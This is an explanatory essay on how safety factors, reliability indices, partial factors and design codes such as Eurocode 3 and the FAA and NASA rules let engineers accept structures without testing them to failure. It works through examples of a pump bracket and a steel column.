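# Safety factors, design codes and conservatism as substitutes for validation

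## The basic terms: safety factors, codes and validation

A safety factor is a number by which engineers multiply the load they expect a structure to carry, so that they build it stronger than that load requires. A design code is a published set of rules that an authority, such as a building department or an aviation regulator, accepts as sufficient for a stated class of designs. Both let people put a structure into service without first loading it until it breaks. Most buildings go into service this way, since nobody builds a second copy to test to failure, and so do some parts of aircraft and spacecraft.

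### A bracket that must hold 10 kN

An engineer designing a steel bracket to fix a pump to a wall calculates that the pump will pull on it with a force of at most 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a small car. This force is the limit load. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) defines the limit load as the largest load, or combination of loads, that a structure may meet during its service life under all expected conditions of operation. The 10 kN therefore allows for the pump starting, stopping and shaking, but not for a forklift backing into it.

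The load on the bracket comes from its surroundings, while strength is a property of the bracket itself. Engineers usually work with two strengths. The metal bends permanently at the yield strength and breaks at the ultimate strength. Suppose this bracket yields at 13 kN and breaks at 16.5 kN.

The engineer now applies a safety factor of 1.5, and so requires the bracket to carry 15 kN without breaking. The number is the usual one in aviation: the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets it for large transport aircraft unless another rule specifies otherwise, and the eCFR, the online edition of the same US regulations, has the same figure for smaller airplanes. Such numbers grew largely out of past successes and failures, as the civil engineer Galambos notes. To see how far the bracket clears the requirement, the engineer computes its margin of safety:

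margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (limit load × safety factor) − 1

For the bracket this gives 16.5 ÷ (10 × 1.5) − 1 = 0.10, which passes because it is zero or more. The "allowable load" is the strength that a designer may count on. NASA wants it based on enough material tests to have a statistical basis, so it is normally lower than the strength of a typical sample.

A bracket that breaks at exactly 15 kN has a margin of zero, but it can still hold 1.5 times the expected load. Some engineers use "factor of safety" for the ratio of a part's actual strength to its load. The engineering blogger Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, gives the example of a one-inch wire rope with a strength of 103,400 pounds and a load of 20,000 pounds, which has a factor of a little over 5. In that usage, the bracket's factor is 1.65. In NASA's usage, the factor is the multiplier that the standard requires,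 1.5 for the bracket, and the margin measures the excess over it.

The wire rope is unusually simple because it has basically one failure mode, or way to fail. Most parts have several. Dr. Drang lists four for an ordinary horizontal beam: it can bend permanently, it can twist and slide sideways, a thin region of it can buckle while the rest stays straight, and its bolts or welds can give way. Each mode has its own strength and therefore its own margin. If the bracket's plate has a margin of 0.10 and its weld has a margin of −0.05, the bracket fails the check even though the plate passes.

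A safety factor against one failure mode may give little protection against another. In *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes*, the engineer William Fairbairn (1864) used a water-wheel to repeatedly lower and lift a weight on an iron beam. Loaded to a quarter of its breaking weight, the beam survived a million cycles with no visible change. Fairbairn then raised the load to two-fifths of the breaking weight, which still left a factor of 2.5 against a single heavy load, and the beam broke after another 5,175 cycles. Engineers now call this failure mode fatigue and check for it separately.

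### Variation and ignorance

Engineers ask for a safety factor even when the bracket breaks at 16.5 kN and the pump pulls with only 10 kN. In *Safety Factors*, Sven Ove Hansson lists five things they use it to guard against: higher loads than they foresaw, worse material than they foresaw, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in the design or the calculation. He classes the first two as variability and the other three as genuine uncertainty.

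Variability is the easier of the two to handle because it can be measured. Steel strength differs from batch to batch, for example, but testing a hundred samples shows by how much. Dr. Drang describes how structural engineers picture the problem, with one curve for the load, another for the strength, and a chance of failure that depends on how much the curves overlap. Wider curves must be further apart to keep the same chance of failure, which means a larger safety factor. A water tank's load is limited by its volume, so its load curve is narrow and a smaller factor gives the same safety. An office floor may carry anything from a few desks to a wall of filing cabinets, so it needs a larger factor.

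Ignorance about the model has no such curve. Suppose the engineer's calculation treats the wall as rigid when in fact it flexes, so that the upper bolt takes more of the load than calculated. Every bracket made to that drawing has the same flaw, and testing a thousand more steel samples would not reveal it. This is model error, the difference between what a calculation predicts and what the real object does. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, starts from the oddity that engineers calculate loads and stresses to 0.01% precision and then add a margin of 50 to 100%. Much of that margin is there because the calculation may not quite match the real bracket and wall.

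A reserve can cover model error. If the upper bolt carries 20% more load than the engineer thinks, a factor of 1.5 is still enough. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) call safety factors indispensable for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability. That is a fair defence, but without such a probability nobody can show that 1.5 is large enough to cover the danger.

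A single safety factor such as 1.5 combines allowances for variation and ignorance. ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware* (2019), a standard from the body that sets common rules for European space agencies and industry, separates them. Its basic safety factors cover the chosen probability of the load level and the assumed scatter in material and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort". A separate model factor covers doubt about the mathematical models that predict loads and load paths. For a new satellite, this factor typically starts at 1.2. Launch vehicles have a further factor for poorly understood failure modes, poorly understood load interactions and untested zones.

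Suppose the bracket is used on a satellite, with a model factor of 1.2 and the same factor of 1.5, ignoring the other multipliers in the standard. It must now hold 10 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 18 kN, so its margin falls to −0.08 and it fails the requirement. If tests then show that the model agrees with measurements, ECSS permits the engineers to reduce the model factor to 1.0. The requirement drops back to 15 kN, and the unchanged bracket passes with its old margin of 0.10 because test evidence has replaced the reserve for uncertainty in the model.

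The same test does not reduce the scatter in the steel, so that part of the reserve has to stay unless someone controls the scatter itself. US rules for smaller airplanes follow similar reasoning. They require the applicant to set a special factor for parts with uncertain design values or variable manufacture, based on things such as the inspection method, the share of parts sampled and the control of the process (eCFR). NASA (2026) makes a related distinction in its revised loads standard, which adds guidance that engineers should not use uncertainty factors in place of factors of safety.

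### What a test can be a test of

Validation is evidence, from tests or service, that a design behaves as predicted or that the model used to judge it predicts accurately. It is narrower than verification, which for NASA means any combination of test or analysis showing that the hardware meets its requirements. An engineer can verify a bracket by analysis alone, but validation requires evidence at some point from a real bracket of that design or a closely similar one.

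NASA sorts strength tests into three types by purpose, and people often treat a pass in one as a pass in another.

A design test checks whether brackets built to this drawing are strong enough. In what NASA calls the prototype approach, engineers build an extra bracket from the same drawings and by the same processes as the one that will fly, and load it to the full ultimate requirement. NASA's factor for metal is 1.4, so the extra bracket must hold 14 kN. In the cheaper "protoflight" approach, engineers build no extra bracket. They load the flight bracket itself to 1.2 times the limit load, 12 kN, and then inspect it. Since they intend to fly it afterwards, it must not bend permanently, and NASA therefore raises the safety factor on yield from 1.0 to 1.25. The example bracket, which yields at 13 kN, meets this requirement with a margin of 0.04. But no test has shown that it can hold 14 kN,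 and NASA acknowledges that the approach does not directly verify the yield and ultimate failure modes by test. Even in an ordinary test programme, then, a little extra strength can substitute for part of a test.

A test of the model checks the calculation. Engineers glue strain gauges to the bracket, load it in steps, and compare the readings with the predictions. The bracket may hold 14 kN, and so pass as a design, but stretch a third more than predicted, which shows that the model is inaccurate. FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying large aircraft, advises manufacturers to investigate such a mismatch whether or not the article breaks early. The FAA regards proof by test alone as impractical in most cases, so most of the evidence for an aircraft's strength comes from analysis. That analysis is only as reliable as its record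 against measurement. The U.S. Air Force likewise certifies aircraft structures mainly by analysis that tests have validated. EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads*, the European rule for large aeroplanes, also requires manufacturers to validate their load calculations with measurements in flight unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

A workmanship test checks one finished article for manufacturing mistakes, such as a bad bond or a void in the material. If the bracket were made of carbon fibre, NASA would normally want every one that flies to be tested at 1.05 times the limit load, or 10.5 kN, under the prototype approach. That test would catch a badly made bracket but show almost nothing about whether the design can hold 14 kN.

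Breaking one prototype also doesn't measure how much the material's strength varies, and the next bracket may be made of weaker steel. The FAA therefore has manufacturers raise the test load when they rely on tests alone for a part that carries flight loads and has no second load path. It accepts a factor of 1.15 for metals, which raises the bracket's test load from 15 kN to 17.25 kN.

### Rules about the object and rules about what it must do

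A regulator can write a prescriptive rule for the bracket, which specifies the object itself (the plate must be at least 8 mm thick), or a performance requirement, which specifies the result (the bracket must hold 10 kN without permanent bending and 15 kN without breaking). The eCFR sets performance requirements for smaller airplanes, whose structure must support limit loads without detrimental permanent deformation or interference with safe operation. ECSS requirements also state what engineers must accomplish and leave them to organise the work.

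Under a performance requirement, the designer may choose any shape but has to show by test or analysis that it works. A prescriptive rule sets dimensions that an inspector can check with calipers. Building codes often let a designer ignore certain failure modes if, say, a flange is thick enough, and Dr. Drang points out that the people who wrote the code have already calculated the safety factors for these cases. Their results hold for the materials, shapes, sizes and loads they considered, which together make up the scope of the code. A plate bracket of ordinary proportions falls within that scope, but a printed titanium lattice may not, since it may have no single thickness to measure.

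Explicit safety factors and rules of this sort developed together in the nineteenth century. Hansson dates the earliest known explicit factors to the 1860s, but Fairbairn describes one from the tubular railway bridges at Conway and the Menai Straits, which were complete by 1850. The engineers first planned for six times the heaviest load, then raised this to eight because the principle of construction was new and the material untried. Later builders put up iron bridges with far less care, and some of these were close to rupture at little more than double their permanent load. Britain's Board of Trade eventually ruled that no wrought-iron railway bridge should carry a stress above 5 tons per square inch.

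Fairbairn thought the rule too crude. Wrought iron resists tension and compression differently, so the strength of a girder depends on how its maker divides the metal between top and bottom. He warned that a badly proportioned girder calculated for six times the rolling load could give way at little more than half its ultimate stress. The Board also did not make clear whether the limit included the bridge's own weight. Fairbairn's complaint applies to prescriptive rules in general, because the one quantity a rule controls is a good guide to safety only if the rest of the design is sensible.

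### When a reserve or a rule may stand in for a test

Engineers regularly skip tests with official approval. NASA permits a "no-test" option for metal structures, generally with larger safety factors, but adds that a larger factor does not justify the option by itself. The project also needs a reason to trust its analysis, which can be that the structure is simple with obvious load paths, or that it closely resembles something engineers have already tested. The FAA similarly accepts analysis without new tests for structure nearly identical to a design whose tests validated the analysis method.

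An engineer who signs off the bracket without a test is therefore assuming that 10 kN is the largest load the pump can produce, that the list of failure modes is complete, that the model's error in each mode is smaller than the reserve, and that the welder does the job properly. If the engineer used a code instead of the calculation, they are also assuming that the bracket resembles those the code's writers had in mind. Spare strength protects against errors in some of these assumptions more than others. A factor of 3 would cover a large error in the load but might do nothing about a vibration that nobody thought to check.

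These methods are easiest to rely on for familiar designs. The FAA defines "new structure" as structure whose behaviour engineers cannot adequately predict from analysis backed by earlier tests, and it typically expects new tests of such structure up to ultimate load. Machine-learning design software can now propose brackets unlike any that have been tested, faster than any laboratory could test them. A regulator might respond by requiring a safety factor of 3 instead of a test at 1.5. Whether that would bound the risk depends on which of the assumptions above the extra strength can cover. The bracket would also be heavier, perhaps by enough to cancel the new shape's advantage.

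## How the size of a safety factor is set

Engineers can keep a safety factor that has worked well and adjust it as they gain experience. They can also measure how much loads and strengths vary, and calculate the factor that makes failure rare enough. The aircraft factor of 1.5 grew out of experience. Modern building codes rely on calculation, but the people who write them use experience to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

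### The aircraft factor of 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his weight. In *Factor of Safety* (1978), the US Air Force engineers Muller and Schmid trace how the factor used in American practice fell from about five to 1.5. In the 1920s the Army and Navy gave each type of airplane a load factor, the multiple of its own weight that it had to carry before breaking. They set no separate safety factor, but engineers assumed the load factors already included one of about 2, because an airplane would break at roughly twice the largest load it was likely to meet.

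Flight tests undermined that assumption. In 1924 the pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in an Army fighter and recorded 7.8 times the force of gravity (7.8 g). The design load factor was 8.5, so the reserve in that manoeuvre was about 9%. No rule stopped pilots from flying this way, and Muller and Schmid conclude that the factor of 2 had been an opinion based on limited data. The Army then raised the design load factor for fighters to 12. Ebner (1957) points out in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* that this gives a safety factor of about 1.5 over the roughly 8 g that pilots had reached.

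The US Army Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a formal requirement in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and added it to its general design handbook in March 1934. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, explain that the Air Corps wanted one strength rule for all types of airplane, and that airplanes with an implied factor of 1.5 were already flying safely. They say the number, like the rules of baseball, has no single origin. Muller and Schmid call it a "compromise opinion" based on flight records.

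The Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tails before it began using the aluminium alloy 24ST, so the factor did not come from that alloy's properties, although some engineers believe it did. 24ST, which came into use in the 1930s, breaks at about 1.55 times the stress at which it yields, so a part that just avoids yielding at the limit load will break at about 1.5 times that load. This match supported the choice of 1.5, but other metals did not fit as well. The ratio of breaking stress to yield stress was about 1.3 for a steel common in airframes at the time and 1.7 for an older aluminium alloy.

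Other countries chose larger safety factors than the American 1.5. Germany used 1.8 from 1936 to 1945, and Britain used 2.0 until 1936. Ebner shows that a larger factor doesn't necessarily make a stronger airplane, because the required strength also depends on the load that the factor multiplies. For very heavy aircraft, the German rules assumed a largest load of 2.0 times the weight, which the factor of 1.8 raised to 3.6. The American rules assumed 2.5 times the weight, which the factor of 1.5 raised to 3.75, so the American airplane was slightly stronger.

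The factor of 1.4 that NASA uses for metal spacecraft has a similar history. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane, mainly to save weight, and used it with a yield factor of 1.1. NASA kept the 1.4 but lowered the yield factor to 1.0. Zipay and colleagues say that NASA made up for the smaller reserve by controlling the loads, for instance by updating the ascent software on launch day and restricting flight on re-entry. A project that uses 1.4 without those controls takes on more risk than the projects whose record supports that factor.

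Engineers also disagree about what 1.5 has to cover. Hansson's list, in the previous section, includes weak material and mistakes in calculation. Zipay and colleagues exclude both, because they hold that weak material belongs in the allowable strength and that engineers have to correct a wrong analysis. They use the factor to cover loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. Without agreement on the list, nobody can derive 1.5 by adding up allowances. *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)* (2004), a US Air Force bulletin, renames the same 1.5 and justifies it by citing accepted American practice.

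That is a reasonable defence for airplanes that resemble earlier ones. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, says that judgment of this kind works while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because engineers then have time to learn from experience. Even then, the risk of failure can be unknown. Ellingwood gives the example of an old building rule that kept stresses below 60% of yield, which implies a factor of 5/3, although nobody knew how likely such a structure was to fail.

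### The reliability index

To estimate that likelihood, engineers use the two overlapping curves from the previous section, one for load and one for strength. A bracket with strength R fails if R is smaller than S, the largest load it meets in service, or equivalently if the natural logarithm of R/S is below zero.

Now assume that the logarithms of R and S each follow a bell curve, and that strength and load vary independently. Write V_R and V_S for the widths (standard deviations) of those two curves. When they are below about 0.30, they nearly equal the ordinary percentage scatter, so V_R = 0.10 means that strength typically varies by about 10%. The difference between two independent bell-curve quantities also follows a bell curve. Here its centre is ln(θ), where θ is the median strength divided by the median load, and its width is √(V_R² + V_S²). The reliability index β is the number of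 widths between the centre and zero:

β = ln(θ) ÷ √(V_R² + V_S²)

The chance of failure is the area under the bell curve more than β standard deviations below its centre. Each extra unit of β cuts that chance very roughly tenfold, according to *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, which describes the method for steel buildings. The 1980 National Bureau of Standards study led by Ellingwood, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, gives the same formula with means in place of medians.

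The ratio θ is larger than the safety factor. A version of the pump bracket that only just meets the factor of 1.5 has an allowable strength of 15 kN against a limit load of 10 kN. A typical bracket, at perhaps 18 kN, is stronger than its allowable strength, and the hardest pull in a typical pump's life is a little less than the limit load, perhaps 9 kN, so θ = 18 ÷ 9 = 2. If strength varies by 10% and load by 20%, the width is √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.224, and β = 0.693 ÷ 0.224 = 3.1. The chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000.

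Suppose the engineer replaces the plate with a shape that nobody has tested. The best estimate of the typical strength is still 18 kN, but it is much less certain, so V_R rises to 0.30. The width grows to 0.361, β falls to 1.9, and the chance of failure rises to 2.7%. To get β back to 3.1, the engineer has to raise θ to about 3.06, which means a typical strength of 27.5 kN. The table repeats the calculation for other values of V_R, with V_S fixed at 0.20.

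| Scatter of strength, V_R | β when θ = 2 | Chance of failure when θ = 2 | θ needed for β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 9.9% | 5.3 |

The required strength grows exponentially with uncertainty. An engineer who is slightly unsure of a new design can restore the lost safety with some extra metal, but one who is very unsure needs several times the strength.

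The accuracy of the result depends on the value of V_R. For an ordinary steel beam, the National Bureau of Standards calculates V_R from three parts: a 10% variation in yield strength, a 5% variation in dimensions, and a 6% scatter in the ratio of tested to predicted beam strength. The last is a direct measurement of model error. Together they give √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.06²) = 0.13.

No such ratio exists for the untested bracket. Its steel and dimensions vary no more than before, so almost all of the rise from 0.10 to 0.30 must come from doubt about the theory. The Bureau says engineers must often estimate such uncertainties from "professional judgment and experience". The formula gives the extra strength needed for a given amount of doubt, but that amount is as much a matter of opinion as the 1.5 was in 1930.

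### Partial factors

A single safety factor applies equally to all loads, though some are much easier to predict than others. In the Bureau's figures, the dead load, which is the weight of the building itself, varies by about 10%. The largest live load, which comes from people and furniture, varies by 25%, the largest wind load by 37%, and earthquake loads by more than 100%.

The difference is most dangerous when two loads oppose each other. The Bureau describes a tower whose weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the wind puts one side under 500 psi of tension. The net tension is 100 psi and the material can withstand 200 psi, so the tower appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, to 600 psi, the net tension reaches 200 psi, the material's limit. Investigators blamed this mechanism for the failure of the Ferrybridge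 cooling towers in England.

Engineers deal with this by splitting the single factor into several, called partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty. For a floor, the Bureau's rule is:

φ × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

The resistance factor φ is below 1 to allow for members that are weaker than expected, and a value of 0.85 suits steel beams. For the tower, the rule multiplies the wind load by 1.3 and the weight that counteracts it by only 0.9. The calculated tension becomes 650 − 360 = 290 psi, which exceeds the 200 psi that the material can withstand, so the design fails the check.

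Partial factors also make the overall safety factor vary from one building to another. For a steel beam, the rule gives an overall factor of about 1.5 if 80% of the load is dead load and about 1.8 if 80% is live load. The designer never calculates a probability, because the committee has already done so and included the result in the factors.

European codes apply the same idea in a different form. *Reliability Requirements* describes how the engineer divides a cautious estimate of the material's strength by one partial factor and multiplies the load by another. In the European model code for concrete that the National Bureau of Standards examined, the divisors were 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for the steel bars inside it. The divisor for concrete was larger because concrete mixed on site varies more than factory-made steel. Committees choose these factors for whole families of structures,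 using general assumptions about uncertainty and the consequences of failure, so the factors suit a typical structure better than an unusual one.

### Calibration to accepted designs

To turn β into partial factors, a committee needs a target value for β, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether that should be 2 or 4. Ellingwood and his colleagues took the target from existing buildings, in a procedure called calibration.

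They first took beams, columns, walls and other members that only just met the 1979 codes and calculated β for each. The results ran from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. Many ordinary beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally agreed that those designs were satisfactory. The group therefore set targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. It then used a computer to search for the factors that came closest to the targets across the usual combinations of loads.

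The group also relied on judgment. The calculation favoured a factor of about 1.1 on dead load, but the group chose 1.2 because it doubted that the profession would accept such a low value. The low target for earthquakes was also a choice. Taken at face value, the calculations implied that codes protected buildings less well against wind and earthquake than against their own weight and contents. The group could have raised the factors to close this gap, but it left them alone, reasoning that buildings did not seem to suffer from the gap and that the whole profession should debate the matter.

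The Bureau wanted the new rules to produce much the same designs overall as the old ones, but with more even reliability. Roësset and Yao, in a review that Elishakoff (2004) quotes in *Safety Factors and Reliability*, wrote more critically that committees chose the factors to reproduce earlier results and past experience, rather than basing them on the actual uncertainties. Both descriptions are accurate. Calibration preserves the lessons of decades of building, along with any excess strength that was never needed and any weakness that no storm has yet exposed.

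American standards adopted the load factors in 1982 and had hardly changed them two decades later. NIST lists Canada, Australia, Japan and the Eurocodes among those that adopted similar load rules. EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the common basis for the others, uses partial factors in the same way. A calibrated factor reflects experience only with structures like those used in the calibration, and the Bureau warned against using its numbers for traffic on bridges or pressure surges in nuclear reactors.

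### Why the probability is nominal

Over 50 years, a β of 3.0 corresponds to a chance of failure of about 1 in 740, and the earthquake target of 1.75 to about 1 in 25. Engineers expect fewer buildings than this to collapse, because "failure" here means that one member reaches its limit, which need not bring anything down, and the calculations leave out the way neighbouring members and cladding share the load. The National Bureau of Standards calls the probabilities "notional" and advises using them only to compare designs.

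One reason for the caution is that the result depends on the far ends, or tails, of the curves, where there is almost no data. The Bureau calculated β for a steel beam under a fixed load and got 3.97 by assuming that the strength follows a bell curve, and 5.25 by assuming that its logarithm does. The average strength and scatter were the same in both cases, but the first result implies a failure chance of about 1 in 28,000 and the second about 1 in 13 million. A few dozen strength tests could hardly distinguish the two assumptions, which differ mainly in how often they predict extremely weak beams.

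Elishakoff bounds the chance of failure without assuming any shape for the distributions, using old results such as Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average. Applied to the original bracket, with a β of 3.1, the one-sided form of the inequality guarantees only that the chance of failure is below about 9%. To guarantee 1 in 1,000 this way, θ would have to exceed 1,000. That is absurd as a design rule, but it shows that the 1 in 1,000 figure comes mostly from the assumed bell curve rather than from the measurements. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* similarly finds that two equally justifiable probabilistic formats for codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

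The calculation also leaves out gross error, such as a missing bolt or a misread drawing. Suppose that 1 bracket in 500 has a mistake bad enough to make it fail under ordinary loads. The true chance of failure is then about 0.3%, not the calculated 0.1%. Raising θ from 2 to 2.45 would cut the calculated figure to about 1 in 30,000, but the true one would fall only to about 0.2%. As the European codes came in, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that changing partial factors affects economy and everyday performance, while gross error in design or construction is the greatest danger to the public.

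Records of real structures are in practice a poor check on how far the calculated figures are off, though in principle they could settle the question. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that because most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength generally remain unknown.

### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

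Some engineers want to stop using the safety factor as the measure of safety. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has engineering significance except as a marker of where the spread lies. It concludes that the probability of failure is the only rational measure and should replace the factor. The table above supports the premise about single values, since a θ of 2 can go with a failure chance of 0.1% or 9.9%. Probabilities also let engineers distinguish a structure that survives the loss of one member from one that doesn't, even if every member has the same factor.

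Ellingwood argues in the NIST retrospective that learning by trial and error may now have unacceptable consequences, because construction methods change quickly and the public expects more. He adds that a designer who works from a target probability can avoid paying for needless strength. He helped create the approach he is defending, but his point about speed is fair. The Air Corps could watch its fighters fly for years before it settled on 1.5, while the designer of a new kind of structure may have no such record.

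Doorn and Hansson argue that probabilistic risk assessment and safety factors complement each other. They regard probabilistic risk assessment, the systematic calculation of how likely failures are and how much damage they would do, as most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure. In most applications, they argue, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, which leaves safety factors to cover what it cannot.

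If a few tests would lower V_R from 0.30 to 0.20, the θ needed for the same β would fall from about 3.1 to 2.4. An engineer can compare the cost of the tests with the cost of the metal they would save, and this comparison is useful even if the true chance of failure is far from 1 in 1,000. The case for replacing safety factors altogether is weaker, because it requires the probability to be accurate, not just consistent from one design to the next.

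Practice has mostly followed Doorn and Hansson's recommendation. In 1978, Muller and Schmid expected that reliability methods would spread but that airframe designers would still need some safety factor, and US rules still require one of 1.5. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, observes that the probabilistic approach should in principle account for every uncertainty, yet building engineers still add separate requirements for robustness and quality assurance.

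For an unfamiliar design, both sides have to guess V_R, and that guess matters more than their dispute. An engineer who puts V_R at 0.30 when it is really 0.50 will choose a θ of about 3 when 5 is needed. The calculated chance of failure will be 1 in 1,000 when the real one is about 1 in 50, and without test results nothing will reveal the mistake.

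## How a code accepts an untested design

Few designers have to guess V_R, because they follow a design code. A new column that passes the code's checks goes into service on the evidence of tests that other people ran on other columns, often decades earlier.

### Checking a steel column

For example, an engineer might use Eurocode 3, the European code for steel structures, to check a hot-rolled, H-shaped steel column in the wall of a hall. The column is 200 mm wide and 200 mm deep, and is held in place at points 4 m apart. Its steel is grade S355, which yields at 355 megapascals (MPa). It carries 550 kN of the building's weight, and wind on the walls adds another 400 kN of compression because the column is part of the bracing.

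The engineer starts by classifying the cross-section. Thin flanges can ripple under compression before the steel reaches its full strength, in which case only part of the area counts. The rules for this go back to tests on thin plates by George Winter and others. According to *A reappraisal of the reliability of local buckling rules*, the design curve is roughly an average of the test results, so some plates were weaker than the curve predicts. This column's flanges are 15 mm thick and stick out less than 100 mm, so they are too stocky to ripple and the full area of 78 cm² counts.

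A slender column can also bow sideways and collapse well before the steel crushes, which engineers call flexural buckling. Eurocode 3 has five curves for it. The engineer chooses one based on the section's shape, proportions and flange thickness, how the mill made it, and the direction in which the column would bow. These details matter mainly because uneven cooling after rolling locks stresses into the steel. The hall column falls under curve c.

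The engineer next works out the loads, taking the weight from the drawings and the wind load from a formula in the code. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from Munich, sets out the steps. The formula starts from the ten-minute average wind pressure, 10 m above open ground, that has a return period of 50 years. The engineer multiplies it by coefficients for the terrain and height, for the shape of the building, and for the way gusts strike and shake it. For road bridges, the Eurocode uses a simple pattern of standard loads, adjusted until it matched the internal forces from traffic measured on European bridges, at a level with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any one year.

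The engineer then calculates the column's slenderness λ, which rises with its length and with the strength of its steel, and here is 1.03. The code's formula turns this into a reduction factor χ, the share of the crushing strength that the column can use:

φ = 0.5 × [1 + α(λ − 0.2) + λ²]

χ = 1 ÷ [φ + √(φ² − λ²)]

The imperfection factor α is 0.49 for curve "c", so φ = 1.24 and χ = 0.52. The column could carry 2,772 kN if it were too short to buckle, but at 4 m the formula gives a limit of 1,445 kN.

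*Improvement of the prediction of the flexural buckling resistance* (Saufnay, Jaspart and Demonceau, 2024) traces the evidence for this formula. In the 1960s the European Convention for Constructional Steelwork ran more than 1,000 column tests in several countries. Researchers combined the results with a theoretical study and checked the safety of the proposed curves by simulating columns with random variations. The factor α accounts for the defects of a real column, namely its locked-in stresses and an initial bow of 1/1000 of its length, or 4 mm here. The figure for the bow dates from 1894, and measurements during the test programme confirmed it.

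Last, the engineer applies the partial factors, multiplying the weight by 1.35 and the wind by 1.5, which gives 742.5 + 600 = 1,342.5 kN, and dividing the strength by 1.0. A divisor of 1.0 still leaves a reserve because the buckling curves already give a cautious value of the strength, not the average. The load factors were calibrated using experience with older buildings. Engineers can also set a strength factor directly from tests. *Resistance Factor for Cold-Formed Steel Compression Members* (2010), a report from Virginia Tech, compares 675 column tests with the strengths that the American code predicts and calculates a factor for each type of cross-section.

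Since 1,342.5 is less than 1,445, the code accepts the column with about 8% to spare. Nobody has loaded this column, or any other of exactly the same size, steel and length, and the engineer has taken no measurements.

### How similar the new design has to be

The old tests are evidence for the hall column only as far as it resembles the columns in them. Its flanges are well inside the tested range, since the test columns were mostly thinner than 40 mm, but its steel is not. Saufnay and colleagues report that the 1960s programme used mild steel, with only a few tests on grades like S355. The programme's researchers concluded that steel strength hardly affected the shape of the curves and fixed them for steel that yields at 255 MPa.

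Later measurements showed that the locked-in stresses do not grow in proportion to the strength of the steel, so a column made of stronger steel loses a smaller share of its strength to them. The curves therefore underestimate the strength of S355 columns. The extrapolation turned out to be safe, but the original tests were too few to show that.

Research on grade S460 eventually led to a better buckling curve for that grade, while every grade up to S420 kept the old one. The hall column would have a calculated strength of about 1,550 kN in S420 and about 1,960 kN in S460, an increase of 27% for steel that is 10% stronger. The metal itself doesn't change that abruptly between the two grades. The jump exists because S460 was tested more, and the revised Eurocode 3 keeps it.

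A column can also match every property that a code lists but differ in one that the code omits. Some mills straighten their sections by running them through rollers, which alters the locked-in stresses. Calculations suggest that American stiffness rules can be unsafe for sections straightened this way, although an inspector could not detect the difference by measuring them.

US aviation law makes similarity an explicit condition for relying on analysis instead of tests. In the eCFR, 14 CFR 25.307 lets manufacturers of large airplanes rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise, they must run tests at loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves at its required strength. eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure* sets the same condition for large helicopters and also applies it to fatigue analysis. A calculation's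 reliability for riveted aluminium panels therefore doesn't justify relying on it for bonded carbon-fibre ones.

The FAA says the basic intent of the airplane rule has not changed since the early 1940s. In its guidance, it asks the manufacturer to sort each structure by how closely it resembles something already tested, and to justify any claim of resemblance. The comparison covers the loads, the stresses inside the part, the layout and load paths, the materials, the deflections, and how far the new stresses exceed those reached in the old tests. If an airplane gets heavier and the manufacturer thickens some parts and enlarges the fasteners to match, the old tests may be enough. If the manufacturer changes the spacing of the wing ribs, so that the computer model needs extensive changes, the FAA may want more tests. How much testing it expects also depends on what would happen if the part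 failed.

Whether a design can be accepted without testing also depends on the type of analysis. The FAA accepts standard formulas, often conservative ones, for structures with well-defined load paths. For complex structures in modern aircraft, it considers finite element analysis reliable only after full-scale tests have validated it. This method divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. It gives an answer for any shape, including those nobody has tested, so getting an answer is little evidence that it is right.

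Eurocode 3, a building code, defines similarity by limits on thickness, proportions and steel grade, which any engineer can check in a minute. Under Rule 25.307, the airplane rule, the manufacturer and the regulator argue over whether a design is similar enough. Checking a list is quicker and more predictable, but the list can only include properties that were known to matter when the code was written.

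### Designs outside the scope

The table of buckling curves does not cover a 3D-printed column with a hollow, branching interior. Codes allow such designs but require other evidence.

The International Building Code, which many American states and cities adopt in some form, lets the local building official approve a design or material that the code does not cover. The official must find the proposal at least equivalent to what the code requires in strength, safety, fire resistance and durability, and can demand tests. The approval applies to that case, and its quality depends on how well the official can judge an unfamiliar design.

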